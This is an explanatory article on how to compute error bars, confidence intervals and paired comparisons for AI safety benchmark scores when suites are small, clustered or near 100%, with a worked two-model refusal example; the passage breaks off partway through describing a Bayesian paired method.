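# Statistical uncertainty in AI safety benchmark comparisons with few or correlated items

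## What a safety score estimates and what an error bar says

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks that developers and outside researchers use to measure how often a language model behaves unsafely, such as by helping with a dangerous request or obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The result is usually one percentage per model, which is uncertain because other prompts of the same kind, or a second run on the same prompts, would have given a somewhat different number. The larger this uncertainty, the harder it is to tell whether a gap between two models reflects a difference in their behaviour or chance. Textbook methods for estimating the uncertainty assume many unrelated prompts and scores well away from 0% and 100%, but safety benchmarks often meet neither assumption.

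### From a request to a percentage

The JailbreakBench benchmark includes 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse, such as a request to explain how to tamper with voting machines. Each request is an *item*, a single test in a benchmark, and the full set of items is the *suite*. In other benchmarks, an item may be a question, a scenario or a whole task for an AI agent. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on these requests and scored each reply 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The average of the 100 scores is the model's refusal rate.

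A *judge*, often a second language model, decides whether each response counts as a refusal. In *RAS* (2026), the judge is a fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral-7B that returns 1 when a response directly assists with the harmful request and 0 otherwise. The average is the attack success rate, and lower is safer. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, sets rules for borderline replies. It counts a safety disclaimer followed by real instructions as compliance and a refusal that adds only harmless alternatives as a refusal, with a third label for empty or gibberish replies. The judge model declined to grade 34 of the 800 cases, so a native-speaking author labelled them by hand. The usual error bar is calculated from the final ones and zeros and doesn't account for how they were assigned.

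Developers publish such averages when they release a model, and the gaps between them are small. Anthropic tests refusals with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists five models whose rates of harmless responses, without a system prompt, range from 96.34% to 97.46%, a spread of about one point. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new model 94.67% and described it as almost two points below Opus 5. Scores can also delay a model's deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company now runs "blocking" alignment evaluations before it makes a model like Astra broadly available, even to its own staff. The same document sets aside a decline in one category of image tests, hateful content, as not statistically significant. That could mean that Astra is no worse than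 its predecessor in that category, or that the test had too few items to detect a real decline.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

A refusal rate of 90% on 400 requests describes one run on those requests, but the reader of the score wants to know how the model would respond to others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly assumes that the evaluator drew the items at random from an infinite, unseen *item population*, and treats the observed average as an estimate of the population average. Chance affects this estimate in two ways. The evaluator might have drawn easier or harder items, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls the "luck of the draw". And a model that samples its replies may refuse a given request nine times in ten, in which case a single run records a 1 or a 0 where the underlying value is 0.9. The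 ordinary error bar presupposes a random draw of items, though it is open to dispute whether a suite that experts wrote by hand resembles one.

The *standard error* is the estimated standard deviation of the score over repetitions of the evaluation, or roughly how far the score would typically land from its long-run average. For an average of ones and zeros over unrelated items it is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ),

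where *p* is the score and *n* the number of items. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 400 the result is 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Because *n* stands under a square root, an evaluator needs four times as many items to halve the error. *Safety Game* (2025) applies this formula to suites of very different sizes, the smallest with 221 items and the largest with 11,435. At a score of 90% the standard error would be 2.0 points on the first and 0.3 on the second.

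A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a procedure that should contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The most common method, the *normal-approximation interval*, takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 87.1% to 92.9% for the 400 requests. This method works because, under the central limit theorem, averages of many independent draws follow a bell-shaped curve whatever the distribution of the individual draws.

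An interval's *coverage* is the share of repetitions in which it contains the true value. If 1,000 evaluators each drew a fresh suite and computed a 95% interval, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true rate. If only 880 do, the coverage is 88% and the intervals are too narrow to be called 95% intervals. Coverage is a property of the procedure, so a 95% interval from 87.1% to 92.9% does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Finding that probability requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an explicit assumption about how plausible each rate was before the test.

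In published scores, ± can mean either a standard error or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. According to statsforevals, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the error bars in AI reports are almost always standard errors, and most are not clearly labeled. OpenAI's jailbreak table labels its brackets as 95% intervals, but the captions of Anthropic's refusal tables do not define ±. In those tables, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73) and Opus 5 scored 96.34% (± 0.16), a gap of 1.67 points. Assuming the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.2 to 3.1 points if the ± figures are standard errors, and from about 0.9 to 2.4 points if they are half-widths of 95% intervals. Opus 5 is ahead on both readings, but the first interval only narrowly excludes zero.

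### Comparing two models on the same items

That calculation treated the two scores as if they came from separate tests. When both models answer the same items, an analyst can do better with a *paired comparison*, which uses the difference between the models' scores on each item. Items that both models pass or both fail contribute a difference of zero, so only the *discordant items*, which one model passes and the other fails, provide evidence about which model is safer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten models on 1,445 prompts using McNemar's test, a standard method that counts the discordant items in each direction.

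The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally safe. Suppose they disagree on six unrelated items and the same model passes all six. If the models were equally safe, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, so the probability that all six favour the same model would be 2/64, or 0.03. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The 0.03 is not the probability that the models are equally safe. A large p-value is not evidence that they are equally safe, either. With only four disagreements, all in favour of one model, the p-value is 2/16, or 0.13, even though this is the most lopsided result that four disagreements can produce.

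Analysts can also compute a confidence interval for a paired gap. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measured how much more safely models respond when the text states a harmful aim openly than when they have to infer it. Because each of the 100 requests appeared across 15 models and several arrangements of the text, the researchers resampled whole requests with replacement 10,000 times and recomputed the gap each time (a bootstrap). For the shortest texts, the gap was 44.4 points, with a 95% interval from 40.4 to 48.4. With an interval that wide, a 44-point gap is clearly distinguishable from zero, but a 2-point gap would not be.

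### Two correlations with opposite effects

The word "correlated" turns up in two places in this subject, and readers easily run the two together.

Items within a suite may be correlated. Items that tend to succeed or fail together, such as several rewordings of one scenario, form a *cluster*. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike the scores of two items from the same cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). This correlation makes a score less certain. Suppose that the 400 requests are 80 scenarios in five wordings each, and that a model always treats the five wordings alike. The evaluator then has only 80 independent observations. At a score of 90%, the standard error is 3.4 points, whereas the formula for 400 unrelated items gives 1.5. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the clusters made the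 standard error about three times as large.

Failures in safety suites often share a cause, so they are not independent evidence. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from one policy area, illegal substances, where Anthropic repeatedly saw the model refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents under different prompt conditions, pools scenarios, repeated runs and variants in its significance tests and acknowledges that this makes the standard errors too small. Sixteen of its 18 planned comparisons were significant. When the researchers kept one random run per configuration, 13 of the 16 stayed significant in all 100 random selections, and the three that did not were the smallest effects. Pooling therefore did little harm to the large effects, but disputes about which of two released models is safer mostly concern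 small ones.

The results of two models on the same items may also be correlated, because the models tend to fail on the same requests. This correlation makes the estimated difference between the models more precise, because the shared difficulty of the items cancels out. Suppose two models each score 90% on 400 unrelated items. If their failures are independent, they will disagree on about 72 items, and the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points. If their item scores correlate at 0.5, they will disagree on about 36, and the standard error falls to 1.5 points. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks and calls the gain in precision "free", since it requires no further testing.

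Ignoring correlation between items usually makes a gap between two models look more convincing than it is, and ignoring correlation between the models makes it look less convincing. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Pairing the models' scores by item does not remove the need to account for clustering, because the differences can also be clustered.

### A worked data set

An invented example has both features. Models A and B each receive 100 harmful requests, made up of 20 scenarios in five wordings each. A refusal counts as a pass. A refuses 96 requests and B refuses 90. B fails every wording of scenarios 1 and 2. A fails one wording of each of those scenarios and two wordings of scenario 3.

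| Scenario | Items | A refuses | B refuses | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 to 20 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 96 | 90 | 88 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The gap is 6 points in favour of A. The bottom row shows ten discordant items, eight of which favour A. The rows above show that those eight come from two scenarios and the other two from a third, and that the models do not differ on the remaining 17 scenarios. How much confidence the 6-point gap deserves depends a good deal on whether the analyst's formula uses only the item totals or also accounts for how the items are grouped into scenarios.

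The example also combines the three conditions that make the usual methods unreliable. First, suites may have few items. On multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reported 54% (± 14) for one model and 69% (± 9) for another. Second, items may be correlated, as is likely in Anthropic's newer test of influence operations, which draws ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. Third, scores may be close to 100%, where the simple formula is unreliable. Opus 5 has a rate of 100.00% on harmful child-safety requests, printed with no error bar, and at that score the formula gives a standard error of zero no matter how few items there are.

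There are four main views on what to do about it. The large-sample view, which Miller sets out, is that the normal-approximation interval is sound as long as the analyst corrects the standard error for clusters and pairing. The small-sample view, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) take in *Position*, is that methods based on the central limit theorem usually understate the uncertainty badly on suites of fewer than a few hundred items, so evaluators should use methods made for small samples. Proponents of the multilevel view fit a single regression to all the results, with separate variance terms for models, items and clusters. Others hold that sampling error is the smaller problem, because choices such as which judge to use can move a score further than the draw of items does. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that harmful-compliance scores depend strongly on the judge.

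## The large-sample view: standard errors adjusted for clusters and pairing

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, wants a score to represent the whole population of items. Anthropic's summary of his paper gives the practical reason that the original conclusions should generally hold for a new benchmark with the same spread of difficulty. Treating the items as draws from a population makes a benchmark score the same kind of quantity as a survey estimate, for which social scientists already have standard error formulas.

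The main advantage of these formulas is that they require only the score on each item and a label for its cluster. The analyst doesn't have to choose a prior or specify a regression model. The central limit theorem covers any score with a finite variance, so the same calculation works for binary scores and partial credit. Readers can also use two published scores and their standard errors to test the difference between them, even if the two developers ran different random subsets of the items. The corrections for clusters and for pairing each add one term.

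### The plain standard error

Let *s*ᵢ be a model's score on item *i*, and *p* its average over *n* items. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself, which contributes that term's own variance. If the evaluator drew the items independently, the covariance of any two different items is zero and only the *n* variances remain. Turning the sum into an average divides its variance by *n*². The variance of the score is therefore Var(*s*)/*n*, and its standard error is

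√( Var(*s*) / *n* ).

When every score is one or zero, Var(*s*) equals *p*(1 − *p*), which gives the textbook formula for a proportion. For partial credit, the analyst estimates Var(*s*) by averaging the squared deviations (*s*ᵢ − *p*)². (Miller divides by *n* − 1 rather than *n*, which changes the standard error by half a percent at 100 items.) Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used *p*(1 − *p*) even for fractional scores, which tends to make intervals too wide. The report also did not adjust for clusters in reading-comprehension benchmarks, which probably made those intervals too narrow.

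### What clusters add

When items come in clusters, the covariances between items of the same cluster do not vanish. The clustered formula estimates them from the data and adds them back:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(plain) + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *p*)(*s*ⱼ − *p*),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items *i* and *j* that share a cluster.

SE²(plain) is the variance the score would have if all items were unrelated. Each product in the sum compares two items from the same cluster. It is positive if the model passed both or failed both, and negative if it passed one and failed the other. If items within clusters are unrelated, the products cancel out on average and the clustered standard error reduces to the plain one. If items in the same cluster always have the same result, each cluster counts as a single observation. The sum leaves out pairs from different clusters because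 the formula assumes that the evaluator drew the clusters independently. The factor 1/*n*² again converts a sum into an average. A cluster of five items has 20 ordered pairs and a cluster of ten has 90, so large clusters can increase the standard error a lot.

In the two-model example, model B scores 0.9, so a failed item deviates from the average by −0.9 and a passed item by 0.1. B fails all five wordings of scenarios 1 and 2, and each of these scenarios contributes 20 products of 0.81, or 16.2. Each of the other 18 scenarios contributes 20 products of 0.01, or 0.2. The total is 36, and dividing by 100² gives 0.0036. Adding this to the plain variance of 0.0009 gives a clustered variance of 0.0045, which raises the standard error from 3.0 points to 6.7. The ratio between the two standard errors is √5, the largest that equal clusters of five can produce, because B gets the same result on all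 five wordings of every scenario. Most of model A's few failures are in scenarios where it passes other wordings, and its standard error rises only from 2.0 points to 2.3. The correction depends on the model as well as the suite, so an analyst can't apply one model's ratio to another.

Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Plain SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
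|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 maths problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Because the variance grows with the square of these ratios, the 9,622 questions in DROP give about as much precision as 1,030 unrelated ones. RACE-H, another reading-comprehension benchmark, has about three questions per passage compared with DROP's sixteen, and the correction makes little difference there. MGSM is the most similar to a safety suite full of reworded items, since each of its clusters is one maths problem in ten languages. If the models had scored the same on all ten versions of each problem, the ratio would have been about 3.2.

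Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated suites of 250 clusters and found average ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 as the clusters became more alike internally or larger. The simulations also show a strength of the formula, which works directly from the observed products and doesn't assume a particular distribution of scores or the same degree of similarity within every cluster. None of this evidence comes from safety benchmarks. A threefold error on DROP is a reason to check refusal suites for the same problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is there.

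### Comparing two models

If two scores come from separate tests, their variances add:

SE²(unpaired) = SE²(A) + SE²(B).

In the example, this gives the gap a standard error of √(2.0² + 3.0²), or 3.6 points. Dividing the 6-point gap by 3.6 gives a *z*-score of 1.7, below the 1.96 that corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

When both models answer the same items, their scores have a covariance, and the analyst subtracts it twice:

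SE²(paired) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 × *r* × SE(A) × SE(B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' item scores. The easier route to the same number is to take the difference between the models on every item and apply the plain formula to the differences. Only shared difficulty contributes to the covariance, as Miller points out, because chance in one model's reply is unrelated to chance in the other's. Models A and B agree rather little on which requests are hard, since only two defeat both of them, and *r* is 0.27. The differences are +1 on eight items, −1 on two and 0 on ninety, for a standard error of 3.1 points and a *z*-score of 1.9. The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 12.1 points.

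The last step is to apply the clustered formula to the differences. Summing all the products within a cluster, including each item's product with itself, is the same as squaring the cluster's total deviation, so the calculation needs only the cluster totals. If the 6-point lead were spread evenly, every scenario would have a total difference of 0.3. Scenarios 1 and 2 each have a total of 4, so they deviate by 3.7. Scenario 3 deviates by −2.3 and the remaining 17 by −0.3 each. The squares add up to 34.2, and dividing by 100² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.8 points.

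| Standard error of the 6-point gap | Items treated as unrelated | Clustered by scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.6 points (*z* = 1.7) | 7.1 points (*z* = 0.8) |
| Paired | 3.1 points (*z* = 1.9) | 5.8 points (*z* = 1.0) |

With pairing alone, the lead is on the edge of statistical significance. After also adjusting for clusters, the interval runs from −5.5 to 17.5 points, and the lead is about as large as its standard error. Pairing reduces the standard error in both columns, but by much less than clustering increases it.

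Clustering can also change conclusions on real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions. It counted a gap between adjacent models in the ranking as resolved only if the gap was at least 2.8 standard errors wide. Four of the nine gaps failed this test with paired, unclustered standard errors, and six failed when the questions were clustered into 14 subjects.

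### What repeated runs can remove

Miller separates the luck of the item draw from the randomness of the model's replies by writing each item score as *s* = *x* + ε. Here *x* is the model's average score on that item over endless runs, and ε is the luck of a single reply. Since ε averages zero on every item, the two variances simply add:

Var(*s*) = Var(*x*) + average Var(ε).

Var(*x*) reflects how much the items differ in difficulty. It is a property of the item population, and only adding items reduces its effect on the score. An evaluator can reduce the variance due to replies by running every item *K* times and averaging, which divides that variance by *K*.

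Miller's worked example assumes that scores are ones and zeros and that the model's chance of passing an item, *x*, varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across items. Var(*x*) is then 1/12 and the reply variance, *x*(1 − *x*), averages 1/6, so the total variance with one run per item is 1/4. Two runs per item cut the total by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. Adding runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the 1/12 from item choice remains, so the standard error can fall by at most 42%.

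The variance may divide differently in other suites. Suppose a model refuses 90% of 400 requests. If it refuses each request nine times in ten, all the variance comes from the replies, and repeated runs can remove nearly all of it. If it always refuses the same 360 and never refuses the other 40, repeated runs remove none. A single run gives about the same score in both cases, and the plain standard error formula is the same.

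*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured this split between noise from replies and noise from item choice, which Miller did not, for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. After pairing, the noise from replies is usually larger, because models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to item choice was typically less than half of that due to replies. On HumanEval, with 164 coding problems, an unpaired comparison with single runs needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance, and a paired comparison with averaged runs needs 2 to 4. Averaging therefore reduces the noise in a paired comparison more than one would expect from Miller's example of a single score. However, Wang's benchmarks all measure whether answers are correct, and Wang did not apply the clustered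 correction. On a suite made of rewordings, the noise from item choice would be larger than in these results.

Analysts can also make two errors when calculating uncertainty from repeated runs. One is to treat *K* runs on *n* items as *Kn* items. Five runs on 100 requests yield 500 replies but cover only 100 requests. The five replies to each request form a cluster, so the analyst should average them and compute the standard error from the 100 averages. The other error is to run the suite several times and report the standard deviation of the overall scores, which omits the uncertainty from the choice of items. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically and get 50 and 52 right. Rerunning them would give the same scores, but a new set of 100 questions would typically change each score by about five points.

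On some benchmarks, the evaluator can remove the reply noise completely. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token (a word or fragment of a word), the evaluator can use the probability the model assigned to the correct token as the item score. This doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, or for a refusal suite in which a judge reads whole replies.

### Why not lower the temperature

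Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so in principle repeated replies are identical and there is no reply noise. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise in a score, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature.

In his first example, a model answers true-or-false questions with one token, and at temperature 1 its chance of being right is again uniform between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always passes the questions where that chance was above one half and always fails those where it was below. The reply variance disappears, but Var(*x*) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Wang observed a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark, where item choice accounted for most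 of the variance at a temperature of 0.2 and reply noise for most of it at 0.8, with a similar total at both.

In Miller's second example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly ranges from 1/3 to 1. Lowering the temperature to zero moves the average score from 2/3 to 3/4, so the evaluator is estimating a different quantity. For safety tests, this bias is probably the greater worry. A model that refuses a request nine times in ten under normal use may always refuse it at temperature zero, and the failures the test was meant to find would no longer show up in the score.

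### The bootstrap

Many evaluators estimate standard errors with the bootstrap instead, taking the standard deviation of the score over a thousand or more resampled suites. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average over many items, since the formula gives the same answer without simulation. Bootstrapping individual items also fails to account for clusters, because it treats the items as independent draws. Resampling whole clusters does account for them, but for clusters of equal size it gives the same result as the clustered formula. In the two-model example, resampling the 20 scenarios enough times would give the same 5.8 points.

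Miller makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes or estimators, and some safety benchmarks qualify. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents act with awareness of risk, using 1,249 cases built from 152 source trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task). Some replies lack a valid safety label, so each rate has its own denominator and the clusters differ in size. The paper resamples whole source trajectories 10,000 times. All 20 models acted unsafely more often in cases with no safe path than in cases with one, and none of the 20 intervals for this difference included zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

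### Who uses the approach

The most widely available implementation is in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework. Inspect already computed the plain standard error correctly when Miller wrote, and added a clustered version in February 2025. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect by default averages repeated runs of an item before computing the error, but it reports the plain standard error unless the analyst names the field that identifies the clusters. For scores of one or zero, UK AISI's documentation recommends a Wilson interval over the standard one, so UK AISI accepts part of the small-sample objection.

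Government testers have also treated tasks as a sample. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. They used the plain formula to put a standard error on each average, partly because results depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. On 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% within ten attempts and the best comparison model solved 35%. That formula gives an unpaired standard error of about 11 points for the gap, which is larger than the gap. CAISI, the American institute's successor, also shows standard errors for the benchmark scores in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

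*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library of the same name that takes a table of item scores and returns the gap between two models with an interval and a p-value. Chandrahas credits Miller for the treatment of clusters, although the library resamples whole clusters instead of using his formula. The library also corrects for the number of comparisons, which Miller's two-model formulas do not. This correction matters for rankings. In a simulation of four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found that testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference 19% of the time.

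Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, another general-knowledge benchmark. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant. The test had to be unpaired because the item-level results were not public. Chandrahas notes that a paired test could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps. It might well have reduced it to zero, since all three gaps pass the corrected threshold under the paired formula if the models' item scores have a correlation of 0.3, the bottom of the range that Anthropic reports for frontier models. The case study therefore supports publishing item-level results more than it supports doubting this ranking.

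### What has to hold

Kotawala notes that unless the items are a random draw from a population, the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and there is nothing to test. The clustered formula requires further conditions.

The clustered standard error needs many clusters, because the central limit theorem now applies to clusters and the number of items no longer matters much. DROP has 588 clusters. The two-model example has 20, and two of them account for 80% of the clustered variance of the gap. If the evaluator had happened to draw a suite without scenarios like those two, B would have scored 100% with a standard error of zero. UK AISI partly allows for this in Inspect by widening the interval when there are few clusters. The clusters must also be independent. Two scenarios about different drugs have separate cluster labels, but if a model fails both because of the same gap in its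 training, they are closer to one observation than to two.

Finally, the analyst has to know the clusters in advance. Anthropic recommends clustering on the "unit of randomization", meaning whatever the evaluator sampled as a block, such as a passage of text. In a safety suite that would usually be the scenario, provided the developers recorded which prompts came from the same one. Broader categories are harder to judge. Kotawala clustered MMLU-Pro by subject, but nobody drew those 14 subjects at random from a larger pool, and a new edition of the benchmark would presumably cover the same ones. If so, treating them as clusters may overstate the uncertainty. It is best to choose the clusters before seeing the results, because an analyst who chooses afterwards can pick between a standard error of 3.1 points and one of 5.8 for the 6-point gap between A and B.

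## The small-sample view: exact, score and Bayesian intervals

The normal-approximation interval, called the Wald interval when the score is a proportion, relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer and colleagues (ICML 2025) accept the theorem's use for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. Many tests of difficult or specialised skills are small because they are expensive to write. Their examples include AIME, with 15 competition mathematics problems, and MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning contests. They also argue that a benchmark's total size doesn't justify using the theorem when its sub-tasks differ, because each sub-task then needs its own error bar. The same problem arises when a developer reports the results of a refusal suite by policy area.

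### How a lucky run misleads

The Wald interval uses the observed score twice, as its centre and in its standard error. A lucky run therefore both moves the interval away from the true rate and shortens it. Suppose model A's true refusal rate is 96% and it refuses 99 of 100 requests. The standard error falls from 2.0 points to 1.0, and the interval starts at 97.0%, above the true rate. The interval misses the true rate whenever the model refuses 99 or 100 requests, which happens in 8.7% of runs. These runs alone exceed the 5% of misses that a 95% interval allows.

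The formula can also produce impossible values. A's interval for 96 refusals runs from 92.2% to 99.8%, and with one fewer failure it would reach 100.3%. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals that included impossible values, and others with zero width, in real results on a 20-question test of tool use.

### The simulations

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true rate, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated their data. They drew 100 true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. For each of these 80,000 data sets, they computed intervals by several methods at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the simulation with five random seeds, and the coverage figures barely changed.

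For one model and unrelated items, the 95% normal-approximation interval had an actual coverage of 92.5% at 100 items. Its coverage was worse on smaller suites, while two of the alternatives described below stayed close to 95%. Bowyer and colleagues call the normal approximation's undercoverage "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems too strong at 100 items. Coverage of 92.5% corresponds to a normal interval extending 1.78 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, so the error bar is in effect about a tenth too short. By comparison, allowing for clusters more than doubled model B's standard error in the two-model example.

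They then made the data more realistic in three ways.

- **Clustered items.** Each cluster had its own pass rate, scattered around the model's overall rate. Neither the plain standard error nor Miller's clustered one reached the stated coverage in small suites. Only a Bayesian model with the same cluster structure did. The simulated clusters were tight, with an intraclass correlation that averages about 0.6.
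- **Two models tested separately.** The normal interval for the difference fell far short when there were few items. Replacing 1.96 with a value from the *t*-distribution, the usual textbook remedy for small samples, improved coverage, but at the smallest sizes the intervals were more than 100 points wide.
- **Two models on the same items.** The models' results were usually positively correlated. The normal and bootstrap intervals again covered too little in small suites, and a Bayesian model of the pairs came close to the stated level.

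### Better intervals for a single score

The *Wilson score interval*, from 1927, computes a separate standard error for each candidate true rate *q*, √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), whereas the Wald interval uses a single standard error based on the observed score. The Wilson interval includes *q* if the observed score lies within 1.96 of *q*'s standard errors. For model A, a true rate of 91% implies a standard error of 2.9 points, so the observed score of 96% is 1.7 standard errors away and the interval includes 91%. A true rate of 99% implies a standard error of 1.0 point, so the score is three standard errors away and the interval excludes 99%, although the Wald interval includes it.

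Solving for the two candidates exactly 1.96 standard errors away gives

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

with *z* = 1.96. Because *z*² is close to 4, the centre of the interval is about where the score would be after adding two passes and two failures. A's interval is centred on 94.3% and runs from 90.2% to 98.4%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which A would have had a 2.5% chance of 96 or more refusals, and its upper limit is the rate at which A would have had a 2.5% chance of 96 or fewer. This gives an interval of 90.1% to 98.9%. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. Its intervals are long, however, because refusals come in whole numbers and the probability of missing the true rate is usually well below the permitted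 5%.

A Bayesian calculation needs a *prior*, a distribution over the possible true rates. With a uniform prior, written Beta(1, 1), each pass adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. After 96 passes and 4 failures, the *posterior*, or updated distribution, is Beta(97, 5). Its middle 95% is the credible interval, which for A agrees with Wilson's to a tenth of a point. The Clopper-Pearson limits also come from Beta distributions, Beta(96, 5) for the lower limit and Beta(97, 4) for the upper. The lower limit leaves out the prior's extra pass, which would have raised it, and the upper limit leaves out the extra failure, which would have lowered it, so the Clopper-Pearson interval is wider.

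| Method | 95% interval for A (96 of 100) | Coverage with 100 items if the true rate is 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 92.2% to 99.8% | 90.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 92% to 99% | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 90.2% to 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 90.2% to 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 90.1% to 98.9% | 96.4% |

Each value in the last column is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all results whose interval contains 96%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Beta posterior for a single score and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide.

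### Why the bootstrap fails too

When items are scored 0 or 1, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the Wald formula, even though the evaluator reads the limits directly from the resampled scores instead of assuming a bell curve. Each resample of A's results draws 100 times with replacement from a pool of 96 refusals and 4 failures, so the resampled scores center on 96% with the same spread that the Wald formula gives. If the suite happened to catch too few failures, the resamples will also contain too few on average.

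Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per data set, so too little resampling does not explain the shortfall they found. Arawjo (2026) supports their result in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which tested several variants of the bootstrap on suites of up to 100 items and found them overconfident nearly everywhere. On paired pass-or-fail data, none reached 95% coverage even at 100 items. To correct the bootstrap, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes adding one or two imaginary passes and an equal number of imaginary failures to the data before resampling. This pulls the interval towards 50%, much as the Wilson formula does.

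### Two models that rarely disagree

Two models tested on the same suite may disagree on very few items, called discordant items, even if the suite is large. A and B disagree on ten requests, and A does better on eight of them. The exact form of McNemar's test treats the ten requests as flips of a fair coin. The probability of eight or more heads is 56/1,024, and doubling this to allow for an equally large lead by B gives a p-value of 0.11. The paired normal test gives about 0.05.

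The exact test is conservative for the same reason as the Clopper-Pearson interval. With ten disagreements, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 9 to 1. Equally safe models would produce such a split only 2% of the time, so the test's false positive rate is below the nominal 5%, and it misses more real differences. A common compromise, the *mid-p* version, counts the probability of the observed split at half weight. It gives a p-value of 0.07 for A and B.

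A p-value doesn't show how large the gap might be. *Newcombe's interval*, from 1998, combines the two models' Wilson intervals into a range for the gap. A's score is 5.8 points above its lower Wilson limit, and B's is 4.5 points below its upper one. Squaring these distances, adding them and taking the square root gives 7.4 points, so the gap of 6 points has a lower limit of −1.4. The same calculation with A's upper limit and B's lower limit gives an upper limit of 13.8. A version for paired data subtracts a term for the correlation between the models, 0.27 here, and narrows the range to between −0.3 and 13.2 points. Bowyer and colleagues concede that Newcombe's method for separate tests is better than the normal interval, but pass over it because it is harder to implement and, they say, missing from standard software libraries.

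Their own paired method is a simulation in four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 combinations of a true rate for A, a true rate for B and a correlation between them. The prior for the rates is uniform, and the prior for the correlation favours positive values.
2. For each combination, calculate the probability that both models pass an item, that only A does, that only B does and that neither does.
3. Weight each combination by how probable it makes the observed counts, which are 88, 8, 2 and 2 in the example.
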